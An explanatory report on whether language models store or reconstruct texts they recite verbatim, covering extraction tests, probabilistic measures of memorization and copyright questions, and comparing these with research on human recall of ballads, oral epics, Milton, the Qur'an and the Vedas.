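# Verbatim recall in language models: stored text or reconstruction

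## What it means to store a text or to reconstruct it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Most of what they write is new, but sometimes they reproduce a long passage from their training data word for word, which is called verbatim recall. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) gave the open research model OLMo-2-7B the opening words of Abraham Lincoln's 1863 Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago, our fathers". The model continued with "brought forth on this continent a new nation, conceived in liberty", and carried on into the sentence about the great civil war.

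OLMo-2-7B had only those eight words and its roughly seven billion parameters to work with, so the rest of the speech had to come from the parameters. They may store the speech as a sequence, which the opening words trigger. Or the model may reconstruct the speech each time it recites it, using general knowledge of English and a few remembered details.

Tracing the output back to training documents is of limited help, because it estimates which documents influenced the output but doesn't show what the model retained from them. Dagli and colleagues estimated which documents had most influenced the recital, and the top two were an article about the speech and a polemic about a government shutdown under Obama. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tested the same speech on a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, and the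 most influential sequence they found contained the passage itself.

This distinction also matters in copyright law, and courts have begun to address it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that if a model contains a copy of a book, making or downloading the model is itself copying, even if nobody ever prompts it for the book. If the model only holds information from which it can assemble the text when prompted, the output may infringe but the model probably does not. In 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics (the case is under appeal), while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy.

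### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed. To continue a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A decoding rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process.

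Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same opening yields the same continuation, apart from small effects of hardware and settings. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the continuation can differ from run to run. Lemley and Cooper illustrate greedy decoding with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and at each step the next token of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had by far the highest probability.

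Work on recall often uses two quantities, perplexity and duplication. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a model that is nearly certain of every token has a perplexity close to 1. Duplication is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training data. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that recited sequences tend to have low perplexity and many duplicates. Typical examples of such sequences are software licenses, liturgy and web-page boilerplate.

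Nearly all of these models are stacks of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets the computation at one token draw on the model's internal states at earlier tokens, which is how "fathers" can affect a prediction several words later. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the state at each position separately. Either part could store a text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) review earlier work suggesting that MLP layers behave like lookup tables for facts and short word sequences, and that attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, also store facts. They found the evidence mixed for long free-form passages.

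### When a passage counts as recalled

Researchers usually test for verbatim recall by giving the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence (the prefix), letting it continue under greedy decoding, and comparing the result with the next 32 tokens (the suffix). If all 32 match, the sequence is extractable. Prashanth and colleagues use this test on Pythia, a family of small open models with public training data. Much of the evidence on recall comes from Pythia. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) states the test for any number of tokens *k*, while *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) still uses 32. Another common convention is 50 tokens of prefix and 50 of suffix, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes.

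The cutoffs are conventions, and the test is so strict that a sequence fails if a single comma in the suffix differs. *Don't Forget!* itself questions whether requiring such an exact match is a robust definition.

The usual test for memorization, which uses greedy decoding, can miss text that a model sometimes reproduces exactly when sampled. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the largest Pythia model. Greedy decoding produced the first 36 tokens of a passage's suffix correctly. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original text. The usual test therefore counts the passage as a failure. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact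 suffix.

They remedy this by replacing the yes or no with a probability. The chance *p* of sampling the whole suffix is the product of the chances of its tokens, each computed given the correct earlier tokens. One pass of the true text through the model gives every factor, so no sampling is needed. The chance of getting the suffix at least once in *n* tries is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 16.2%, 17 tries give a better than 95% chance.

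Small differences in the probability of each token make a large difference to the probability of a whole passage. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, the passage has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that at 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.005. They count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. Even that threshold requires an average of about 0.87 per token. The greedy test can also be too generous. If every token has probability 0.6, each is the most probable choice, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage perfectly, although sampling would produce it only about once in 120 billion tries.

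A model may also produce the right suffix because it was easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the model that recited Lincoln. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall needs no memory of the passage. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be text that was in the training data. At least for ordinary prose, using a longer suffix rules out most correct guesses.

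### Three senses of "stored"

People who say that a model stores a text may mean that the text is *retrievable*, meaning that someone can extract it from the model. This is a claim about the model's behavior, and it depends on the prompt, the decoding rule and the number of attempts. Llama 3.1 70B stores *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in this sense. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted it with a short snippet of the opening and extracted a near-exact copy of the whole book, with a 99.2% match. Most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. Lemley and Cooper tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got fluent prose that did not reproduce the book. They expect courts to adopt something close to this sense and to find a copy in a model only where extracting the work is straightforward.

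A weaker claim is that information about the particular text is in the weights, whether or not anyone can get the text out. Call the text *encoded*. The argument from retrievable to encoded is short. A few words of prompt cannot contain a book, and the weights are the only other thing there is, so a long and distinctive passage that comes out must have left its information in them. Encoding comes in degrees, and one can put a number on it. Imagine a control model, trained in the same way except that it never saw the passage, which gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one quarter. With that model's predictions as a guide, writing the passage down takes 100 bits. With the predictions of a model that gives each token 0.99, it takes less than one. Training on the passage has moved about 99 bits of it into the weights. (The numbers are invented, but the accounting is the standard link between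 prediction and compression.)

A text can be encoded without being retrievable in practice. The continuation of *Sandman Slim* named the narrator, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, though the model could have learned the name from writing about the book. *First Principles* has firmer evidence. It scored every stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* and of a later book by the same author under Llama 3.1 70B, which cannot have seen the later book. It found that 68.5% of the older novel lies in passages more probable than anything in the newer one, once its quotations from earlier works are removed. Only 12.3% lies in passages that 100,000 sampled attempts would be likely to produce. Some of the rest had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so producing one at a thousand attempts a second would be expected to take longer than the age of the universe. The baseline is only one book, but the gap between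 the two percentages is wide.

The strongest claim is that an identifiable part of the weights holds the sequence, and that one could in principle cut that part out. A text held this way is *localized*, as a file on a disk is, because particular ones and zeros make up the file. Lemley and Cooper write that nobody, including the people who build language models, can generally locate a text in a model this way.

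Much of the disagreement over whether models "contain" their training data comes from conflating these claims. Hayes and colleagues state in a footnote that models do not contain bitwise copies of the data, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) include a similar footnote in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. In the 2025 study of books, A. Feder Cooper, Percy Liang and colleagues maintain that memorized text is inside the model. Cooper also co-wrote the Hayes paper, and Liang co-wrote the Liu paper. Their statements are consistent, because the footnotes deny that a model stores its training data as an archive would, while the study of books asserts that the text is encoded in the model.

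### Two senses of "reconstructed"

"Reconstructed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the text is *reconstructible unseen*, meaning that the model could have produced it without training on it. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a list that runs "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which any model that can count will continue correctly. If the list is in the training data, it passes the 32-token test and is retrievable in the fullest sense, even though the weights need not hold anything specific to it.

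Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch, collected sequences that the models completed word for word, deleted every exact occurrence from the data, and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, but much of this was not reconstruction, because near-duplicates and shorter fragments of the same passages were still in the data. When they filtered out partial matches too, the share fell to about 1%. They attribute these last completions to remaining near-duplicates and fragments, and to patterns like counting. The sequences were short, with 25 tokens of prefix and 25 of suffix.

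The other meaning concerns a text that the model did train on. The model produces the text with the same machinery it uses to write everything else, and training on that text added only what the machinery could not supply. This report calls this *reconstructed by general machinery*. Lemley and Cooper report an objection from Adi Haviv and colleagues that seems to support this idea. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to rebuilding pictures from brain scans, where much of the picture comes from the system that does the rebuilding. Lemley and Cooper reply that with a language model there is no separate system, since the model under study generates the text itself. Their reply shows that the text is encoded, but not that it is stored as a sequence, because a single set of weights can hold both a few specifics and the general knowledge used to fill in the rest.

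Huang and colleagues created a case in which a model both stores and reconstructs a text. They continued training a Pythia model on its ordinary data with some recent web passages inserted, and trained a control model without the passages. The first model recited long stretches of the passages, so those stretches are retrievable. They are also encoded, since the two models differ only in the insertions. But given the preceding text, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens. For that quarter, at least, what it had learned from other text was enough. Both models were small, with 160 million weights, and the proportion may well differ in larger ones.

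Lincoln's speech is a similar case. It is retrievable from OLMo-2-7B, at least for the portion Dagli and colleagues tested. It is surely encoded, because general knowledge of English isn't enough to get from "our fathers" to Lincoln's exact sentences. For the same reason, a model that had never seen the speech could not reconstruct it. It is still disputed whether the speech is localized and how much general machinery contributes to each recital.

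## How people reconstruct long texts from meaning, rhyme and rhythm

Psychologists were debating whether people store texts or rebuild them long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett attacked the idea that a memory is a fixed trace that a person later revives. He had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale in which a young man goes to a battle with warriors in a canoe, realizes that they are ghosts, and dies at sunrise the next morning. The readers then wrote the tale out from memory. In some experiments the same person did this several times over a long period, and in others each person's version went on to the next reader. Bartlett picked the story because it would seem strange to his English readers, and their versions became shorter and more conventional. Even single sentences changed. In *Reconstructive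 Recall of Linguistic Style*, Brewer and Hay (1983) point out that one reader recalled "Arrows are in the canoe" as "There are arrows in the canoe".

Bartlett explained these changes with the idea of a schema, which is a person's organized past experience of some kind of thing, such as how stories usually go. Someone recalling the tale starts from a few remembered details and builds the rest to fit the schema.

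Many textbooks conclude from this that Bartlett thought all remembering unreliable. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), argue that this is a misreading, though Bartlett encouraged it by writing in his summaries that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". His theory implies that people change material when they have to force it into a schema, so material that already fits should survive mostly intact. His book also contains cases of excellent recall, including a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of past cattle sales. In an unpublished paper of 1968, Bartlett wrote that he had not meant to rule out literal recall, only to say that it needs "special constricting conditions". But his own experiments gave little support to the idea that material survives when it fits a schema, because he still found plenty of changes when he used more familiar material, such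 as a report of a cricket match.

### Singers who compose as they perform

Oral poetry seemed a good place to look for such conditions because it survives only if people remember it. Between 1933 and 1935, Milman Parry, an American scholar of Homer, recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia and had long conversations with them. His student Albert Lord drew on these for *The Singer of Tales* (1960), as Ranković notes in *Managing the "Boss"*.

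Parry and Lord's explanation depends on the formula, which Parry defined roughly as a group of words that singers regularly use, in the same metrical conditions, to express a given idea (cited in Rosenberg, 1987, *The Complexity of Oral Tradition*). Singers also use themes, which are stock scenes such as an assembly of warriors or the arrival of a letter. With enough formulas and themes, a singer can produce thousands of metrical lines without memorizing them. In the chapter *Singers*, Lord calls composition and performance two aspects of a single moment.

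The singers believed they were repeating songs. One of them, Sulejman Makić, said he could repeat a song after a single hearing, provided he had heard it sung to the gusle, a one-stringed fiddle. In the chapter *Songs and the Song*, Lord explains that a singer feels bound not to change a song, because changing it would falsify history. He keeps the story the same but has never thought of the wording as fixed, so he can sing different words and sincerely report that he has sung the same song.

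Lord could sometimes compare a song with the performance from which the singer had learned it. Avdo Međedović listened to Mumin Vlahovljak sing 2,294 lines, then sang the song himself in 6,313, keeping the story essentially the same. One slip shows him working from habit. In his songs, whoever receives a letter opens and reads it, and the head of the assembly asks about it. He sang that scene here too, forgetting that the messenger in this story was still waiting for a reward, and later had to have the letter read a second time.

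Rosenberg reports that people in oral cultures try to repeat works exactly but seldom succeed outside short genres. The exceptions he lists include Somali poets, who memorize poems that take several evenings to recite, and trained reciters of scripture.

### How constraints narrow the next word

Short rhymes and songs keep their wording much better than epics do. The psychologist David Rubin explains this with a theory based on constraints, meaning anything that narrows which word can come next. He summarizes the theory in *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories* (2009) and in an encyclopedia article, *Oral Traditions*.

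Several constraints help a singer partway through a ballad recall what comes next. The meaning of the story so far limits what can happen, and familiar scripts, such as the arming of a hero, keep events in order. A mental image of the scene brings back the people and actions in it, though not the exact words. Rhythm determines how many syllables the singer has to fill and where the stress falls. Alliteration favors certain opening sounds, and rhyme restricts how the last word of a line can end. Music limits the choice further because the words have to fit the beat and the melody. Singers often need to hum or play a stanza before they can recall its words.

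Meaning or rhyme alone is rarely enough to identify a particular word, but the two together can be. Rubin asks his readers to name a building material, a mythical being and a unit of time, and then to name words that rhyme with "eel", "post" and "beer". Most people will have given none of the three words he has in mind. But if he asks for a building material that rhymes with "eel", a mythical being that rhymes with "post" and a unit of time that rhymes with "beer", the only common answers are steel, ghost and year.

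A hypothetical example shows why meaning and sound together narrow a singer's choice of the next word so much more than either does alone. Suppose the singer knows 5,000 words, of which 50 fit the meaning and 50 fit the sound, with the right word in both groups. If meaning and sound are unrelated, each of the 49 wrong words that fit the meaning has about a 1% chance of also fitting the sound. On average, about 0.5 wrong words fit both, compared with 49 that fit either constraint alone.

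Rubin concludes that once a singer has started, some words don't need to be remembered. This would also explain why people can't say what happens in the middle of a ballad without running through it from the beginning. They need what he calls a "running start" because the earlier words supply the cues. But people would also need a running start to recall a chain of words learned by rote, so this observation doesn't favor either explanation.

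Rubin's best-known example is the counting-out rhyme that begins "Eenie, meenie, miney, mo". He and his colleagues found 82 versions of it, dating back to the 1880s, and most of the differences are small. In the first line every sound belongs to some pattern of rhyme, alliteration or repetition, so changing one word would break its pattern with the others. When the line did change, all of it changed, for instance to "Eena deena dina do".

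The second line, "Catch a tiger by the toe", once had a racial slur in place of "tiger". While the slur was going out of use, people tried at least a dozen other words: baby, beatnik, beggar, feller, lamb, lion, lizard, monkey, neighbor, pig, robber and rooster. The word has to name something that one could catch and that might holler, and most of these do. To fit the rhythm, it needs two syllables with the stress on the first, which rules out "lamb" and "pig". To alliterate with "toe", it has to start with *t*, which rules out the other ten. "Tiger" satisfies all three constraints and is now the only word in wide use. Rubin calls it arguably the best word in the language for its place.

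Still, "turkey" and "toddler" would also fit, so a child who says "tiger" is probably also remembering the word. The constraints cut thousands of words down to a handful, and the child only has to remember which of those is right. Words that have no sound link to their neighbors vary more freely. For example, some versions have "when he hollers" instead of "if he hollers", and the rhyme works with either.

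### What people recall of songs and ballads

Rubin and Wanda Wallace tested whether sound patterns help people remember, using "The Wreck of the Old 97", a ballad about a 1903 train crash in Virginia. They played it ten times to 27 students who did not know it. Ten minutes later, the students recalled 60% of it. For another 27 students, the researchers replaced 24 words to break a sound link, turning "mighty rough road" into "mighty tough road", for example. This group recalled almost as much of the whole ballad, 55%, but only 24% of the replacement words, compared with the first group's 51% of the original words.

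Nobody in the second group recalled "mighty tough road". One student wrote the original "mighty rough road" instead, and two others restored the original wording of another altered phrase, although none of them had heard the originals. Three students is a small number, and "rough road" is a common expression. But a student recalling a stored copy would have no reason to make these errors, and Rubin's theory predicts them.

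Hyman and Rubin (1990), in *Memorabeatlia*, studied songs that people had learned in everyday life. They gave 76 students the titles and first lines of Beatles songs and asked them to recall the rest. The students recalled only 21% of the lines, but they made very few errors, and these rarely broke the song's rhythm, poetic pattern or theme. To check whether mishearing caused the errors, they had 14 students transcribe one song. The transcribers made fewer errors, and different ones, so mishearing was not the main cause.

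Hyman and Rubin conclude that the constraints together can account for the nearly word-for-word recall. The kind of error people made is better evidence for this than the low error rate, since people who got a word wrong usually replaced it with one that suited the song. The low error rate alone does not establish the conclusion, because lines stored as fixed strings would also be recalled with few errors. But the students could not recall the other 79% of the lines, although the same kinds of constraint applied to those lines. The best predictors of whether a student recalled a line were how often the song repeats it and how early it first appears.

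If people use the patterns of a genre to remember its texts, they should remember new texts better as they learn the patterns. Rubin, Wallace and Houston (1993), in *The Beginnings of Expertise for Ballads*, taught 14 students five ballads in five weeks. The ballads had ten stanzas each and averaged 266 words. Every week the students heard one ballad once and wrote down what they could, then heard it four more times and tried again. Half the students learned the ballads in reverse order, so that differences in difficulty between the ballads would not be mistaken for improvement.

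After hearing their first ballad once, the students recalled about a quarter of its words, and they recalled rhyming words no better than the rest. By their fifth ballad they had learned to use rhyme, and after one hearing they recalled 48% of the rhyming words and 38% of the others.

The researchers then asked the students to write a new ballad that could pass as one of the set, and 13 of the 14 managed it within 20 minutes. The five originals had 30 regularities between them, such as the main character's death and the lack of a setting. The new ballads followed 62% of these regularities on average. When the students listed the rules of the genre, they named only 27% of the regularities, and they were no more likely to have followed the ones they named than the others. The researchers also checked two of the new ballads word by word and found no run of more than three words from the ballads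 the students had learned, so these two were not stitched together from remembered lines.

### Sentences without rhyme

Ordinary sentences have no rhyme or regular rhythm, yet people can often repeat one exactly just after reading it. *Very short-term conceptual memory* (Potter, 1993) describes experiments in which Potter and Lombardi tested an alternative to the natural assumption that people briefly hold the string of words in memory. Participants read a sentence one word at a time, at up to ten words a second. As a secondary task, they also saw a separate word close in meaning to one in the sentence, such as "palace" when the sentence mentioned a castle. When they then recalled the sentence, they often replaced the original word with the extra one.

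Potter and Lombardi propose that the reader remembers the meaning of a sentence and builds the sentence again from it, much as in ordinary speech. Words seen recently come to mind most easily, so the new sentence usually has the same words as the original. A person can therefore repeat a sentence exactly without storing its wording. The extra word gets into the repeated sentence because the reader has seen it recently too.

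Later experiments have qualified this account. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* reports that studies with similar designs found that sound and grammar can also interfere with recall, which should not happen if people keep only the meaning. *Does verbatim sentence recall underestimate the language competence of near-native speakers?* summarizes work by Rummer and colleagues, who suggest that people keep the sound of a sentence available when they have to reproduce its exact wording, and that this takes effort. Regeneration is probably only part of how people repeat sentences.

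Brewer and Hay looked for the same process in longer passages. They read students a passage twice and told them to remember it as exactly as they could. Each passage was in a recognizable style, such as that of a business letter, a legal document or the King James Bible, but Brewer and Hay had put some of its phrases into plain English. The students recalled 16% of the phrases word for word and left out 37%. They reworded another 35% but kept the content, and their new wording was more often in the passage's style than in plain English.

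The students recalled about a fifth of the plain English phrases in the style of the passage, so they were using a style they knew to produce wording they had not heard. Brewer and Hay find the same kind of slip in Rubin's 1977 study of famous passages, where 6 of 14 people changed Lincoln's "our fathers" to "our forefathers".

This makes correct recall hard to interpret. If a style offers only one natural way to say something, a person who reconstructs the phrase will produce the original wording. Brewer and Hay think that some of the 16% are certainly successful reconstructions of this kind, and that perhaps most are.

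Brewer and Hay also suggest a way to tell memory from reconstruction. Suppose people hear that a defendant appeared to be "intoxicated" and recall that word correctly. They may have remembered it, or they may have chosen it because it sounds like legal language. An experimenter can check by giving other people the same sentence with "drunk". If they never change it to "intoxicated", style cannot explain the first group's correct answers, and that group probably had some memory of the word itself. Brewer and Hay do not claim that people reconstruct everything. Anyone who speaks a language has stored tens of thousands of words whose forms are mostly arbitrary, and most people know at least a few texts more or less exactly.

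### What constraints cannot supply

Rubin's theory works best for texts dense with patterns. Nearly every word of a counting-out rhyme is linked by sound to another, and "Eenie meenie" has changed little in more than a century. Ballads have fewer such links. Versions of 1600s British ballads found in North Carolina in the 1980s had the same basic ideas and poetic structure, but most of the words were different. The wording of the Yugoslav epics changed at every performance. The comparison is rough because these texts also differ greatly in length, but it fits the theory's prediction.

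The theory explains much less about how people recall prose. Meaning, grammar and style still narrow the choice of words, but they usually leave several good ways to say the same thing. They can therefore explain how someone retells a page accurately, but not how an actor or a trained reciter gets every word right.

Even in verse, people need to remember something about the particular text. Rubin and colleagues' ballad study gives an idea of how much. They printed three ballads with every fifth word missing and asked 13 students who had practised ballads in their course, and 13 control students who had not taken it, to fill the gaps. In the two ballads that the course had not covered, the trained students found the exact word 43% and 53% of the time, and the control students 37% and 49%. Ordinary knowledge of English and the surrounding lines were enough for more than a third of the gaps,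 and practice with other ballads added little.

The trained students had learned seven of the third ballad's ten stanzas. They filled 71% of its gaps correctly, compared with 44% for the control group. Practice with the genre had raised scores by only four to six points on the other ballads, so most of this difference must come from memory of the ballad itself. The control students serve the same purpose as a control model in research on language models. The test probably overstates how much constraints can help during a recital, because the students saw the words on both sides of each gap, while someone reciting has only the words before it.

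Ost and Costall cite a related objection by Brewer and Nakamura that a theory of memory based only on schemas cannot explain how anyone recalls details specific to one event. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who did much to popularize the reconstructive view, compared remembering to rebuilding a dinosaur from a few bones, but he accepted that the comparison only works if there are some bones to start from.

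*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024) builds this combination into a computer simulation of human memory. A neural network supplies the typical features of a kind of image, and the memory of a particular image adds details that the network predicts badly. The simulation stores a detail only if the network's error exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces how much it stores about each image, but makes its recall less accurate and closer to a typical example.

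## How people learn long texts by rote

Some people can recite texts so long, and so exactly, that meaning and rhythm can hardly account for every word. The best-measured case is John Basinger, an American with a background in theatre. In 1993, at 58, he began learning John Milton's *Paradise Lost* to occupy his mind while exercising on a treadmill. The poem has 10,565 lines and more than 60,000 words, with a regular meter but no rhyme. In December 2001 he recited all of it from memory over three days.

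### Testing a man who knew *Paradise Lost*

In *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010) tested how accurately a 74-year-old man, whom they call JB, remembered the poem. He told them that he had studied for about an hour a day, often reciting seven lines at a time. Whenever he finished one of the poem's twelve books, he began performing it and continued to do so while he learned the next. He estimated the total at 3,000 to 4,000 hours, or about 20 minutes a line.

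JB did not know in advance what the test would be. The researchers read him two consecutive lines and asked for the next ten word for word, much as researchers give a language model a prefix and check the suffix. They did this twice for each book, once from the opening and once from around the middle. They tested the odd-numbered books in order and told him where each cue came from, then tested the even-numbered books in mixed order without telling him. In 13 of the 24 trials, he needed to hear more than the two lines to get started, on average 3.5 extra words.

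He got 88% of the words right overall:

| | Cue from the opening of a book | Cue from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered books, in order, location given | 98% | 73% |
| Even-numbered books, mixed order, location withheld | 92% | 90% |

The 73% is low because of two passages. JB recalled only 42% of the Book VII passage and 24% of the Book XI passage, but averaged 93% on the other four. In a later interview, without knowing these results, he called Book VII his least favorite and the hardest to perform. He also said that Books XI and XII were harder to retrieve, perhaps because he had practiced them least. Milton's grammar and meter are no looser in Book XI than in Book I, so if JB's recall had depended mostly on these constraints, he should have recalled both books about equally well.

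Mixing up the order and withholding the location did not clearly harm JB's recall. He could start in the middle of a book without knowing which book it was, so he did not have to recite the poem from the beginning. If he was following a chain of words, he could start at many points along it.

His errors are harder to interpret. A person who rebuilds a line from its sense should replace forgotten words with others, while a person who loses a link in a chain should stop. JB left out an average of 5.25 words per ten lines and altered or added only 1.42, which looks like a broken chain, but most of the missing words came from the two bad passages. Without those, he left out 1.73 words per ten lines, not much more than he altered or added. On a videotape of an earlier, rehearsed performance, both rates were about one word per ten lines. Seamon and colleagues do not list the wrong words, so readers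 cannot check whether they suited Milton's meaning and meter, as the errors in recalled Beatles songs suited the songs.

JB says his memory is otherwise ordinary. He has trouble with names, misplaces his keys and writes himself notes about appointments. He used no memory tricks and credits determination, understanding and practice.

Seamon and colleagues nevertheless think it is wrong to call JB's achievement "brute force, rote memorisation". JB said that as he repeated the words, he began to listen to them and gained insights into the poem. He wanted to know it well enough to tell Milton's story. Actors work in a similar way, according to research the paper cites. They ask what a character wants and why the character would use exactly these words, and they remember the exact wording as a result.

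This describes how JB studied, but the test could not measure how much his understanding contributed. The researchers would have needed to compare him with someone who had spent as many hours memorizing the poem without understanding it. Few people would memorize Milton that way, but many have memorized scripture without understanding it.

### Reciting the Qur'an without knowing Arabic

A Muslim who has memorized the whole Qur'an, about 77,000 words of classical Arabic, is called a Hafiz, or guardian. Candidates typically recite to a teacher, who may ask for the entire text in order or for particular verses from different chapters. Many candidates know no Arabic beyond some phrases that recur in prayers.

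In *Does learning the Qur'an improve memory capacity?*, Black, Mushtaq and colleagues (2020) compared ten Hafiz, who had memorized the Qur'an, with twelve Muslims who had not and ten non-Muslims. They mainly wanted to know whether so much memorizing improves memory in general, and they found no sign that it does. The Hafiz did no better than the others at learning a list of twelve words or a set of abstract designs. Like JB, they had an exceptional memory for one text but not for other things.

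By chance, five of the ten Hafiz did not understand Arabic. Three of these five could write the script, but two could not. In the main test, participants heard a recording of a passage for 15 to 40 seconds and then had to continue it aloud. The Hafiz who understood Arabic scored 12.8 on average, and those who did not scored 12.4. The Muslims who had not memorized the Qur'an averaged 2.4, and the non-Muslims scored zero. When participants had to pick out the Qur'an from three Arabic texts, both groups of Hafiz were almost always right.

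The result surprised Black and colleagues, who had expected ignorance of the language to be a serious handicap. They urge caution because they had not planned the comparison and had only five people in each group, too few for a formal statistical test. They also report completion scores but not how many words each person got wrong, so they could have missed small differences in accuracy. Still, a person who doesn't understand the words can evidently learn to continue the Qur'an from a passage chosen by someone else.

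Understanding could still make the learning faster. The five who knew Arabic reported taking 2, 3, 5, 5 and 25 years, and the other five 2, 5, 5, 16 and 26 years. These times are too scattered to show whether it does. Understanding may also help people who know a text only partly. Among the Muslims who had not memorized the Qur'an, those who understood Arabic averaged 3.7 on the completion test and the rest 0.6, though the first group may have known more of it by heart.

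A reciter who does not understand a text still has some constraints to guide recall. Someone who repeats the Qur'an's 77,000 words for years might absorb the patterns of Arabic without being able to explain them, as students who learned five ballads absorbed the rules of the genre. Black and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which Saleem looked for something like this and found that memorizing the Qur'an had not made non-Arabic speakers any better at detecting patterns in the structure of Arabic words.

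Sound is more likely to help. Reciters give the Qur'an a rhythm and melody that make it similar to music, and Black and colleagues suspect that this supports memory, consistent with Rubin's theory, but they did not test the idea. When they asked the Hafiz about their methods, most described daily practice, and four used recordings to help with pronunciation. One said that people start to forget the text unless they read and recall it ten times a day.

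The Hafiz were noticeably weaker at naming the chapter and verse of a passage than at continuing it. Some teachers may not emphasize chapter and verse, which could explain the difference, but we would also expect it if each stretch of words cues the next, because a reciter could then continue without knowing where the passage is in the book.

### How Vedic reciters protect the order of words

Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest scriptures of Hinduism, use a special technique to keep every word in place. The oldest Veda, the Rigveda, is a collection of 1,028 hymns composed around 1500 BC. Staal (1986), in *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science*, describes how brahmins, members of the priestly class, taught it by mouth from generation to generation. When European scholars first encountered it, the brahmins who knew it by heart did not understand its language. Bronkhorst (2002),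 in *Literacy and Rationality in Ancient India*, writes that the training does not include understanding the text, and that some have considered understanding a hindrance.

Words are easy to lose when reciting Sanskrit, the language of the Vedas, because neighboring words fuse. *Ehi* ("come") and *atra* ("here") become *ehyatra*. In one verse of the Rigveda, *ā*, *ihi* and *ū* run together as *ehyū*. A reciter who does not know the language could drop a small word from such a cluster without hearing anything wrong.

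The first remedy, from around 1000 BC, was a second version in which reciters separate the fused words and pause after each one. This makes every word audible, but if someone forgets a word, nothing in the recitation shows that it is missing. Later reciters therefore added a version in overlapping pairs of words. If the numbers stand for the words of a verse, they recite 12, 23, 34, 45 and so on.

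In English, for example, someone reciting Lincoln's Gettysburg Address might say "four score seven years ago" and not notice the missing "and", because the phrase still makes sense. In pairs, the line becomes "four score, score and, and seven, seven years". Each pair should begin with the word that ended the one before, so if the reciter leaves out the second pair, the jump from "four score" to "and seven" is obvious. To lose "and" without a break, the reciter would have to leave out two pairs and invent a new one, "score seven". Even then, comparing the pairs with the ordinary version would reveal the error.

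Two later patterns add more repetition. In the first, reciters say each pair of words forward, backward and forward again (122112, 233223 and so on). The second adds a third word to each group, so the first group is 1221123321123 and the next starts from word 2. Every word except those near the ends of the passage then occurs thirteen times: five in the group where it is the first word, five where it is the second and three where it is the third.

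Reversing the words also removes most of the help a reciter normally gets, because "score four" lacks the grammar and rhythm of the original. This matters little to someone who learned the words without their meaning. The words also fuse differently in reversed pairs, so a reciter practices each word in several forms. Since the patterns follow fixed rules, anyone who knows the words in order can work out the rest. The patterns are probably more a way to practice and check the original than an extra text to memorize.

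Staal reports that the technique preserves only the form of the text. Scholars in India argued for centuries about what the verses meant, and even about whether they meant anything. But the wording has no variants, and other works always quote the Rigveda identically. The oral traditions of the Vedas differ from one another less than the much later manuscripts based on them do.

Modern training is still intensive. *Brains of verbal memory specialists show anatomical differences* (Hartzell, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reports brain scans of 21 reciters who had each memorized a text of about 40,000 words, and usually parts of others. They had started at about age 12 and trained full-time for seven years, about 10,000 hours in all. They learned face to face with a teacher and used hand and arm movements to mark rhythm and intonation.

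Compared with 21 men of similar age who spoke as many languages, the reciters had more gray matter in over a tenth of the cortex on each side of the brain, including regions that process speech. They also had more in the rear part of the right hippocampus, a structure involved in forming memories, and less in its front part. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in London taxi drivers, who memorize the city's streets. Hartzell and colleagues found no difference in frontal regions associated with grammar and meaning. They suggest this may be because reciters do not have to put ideas into words.

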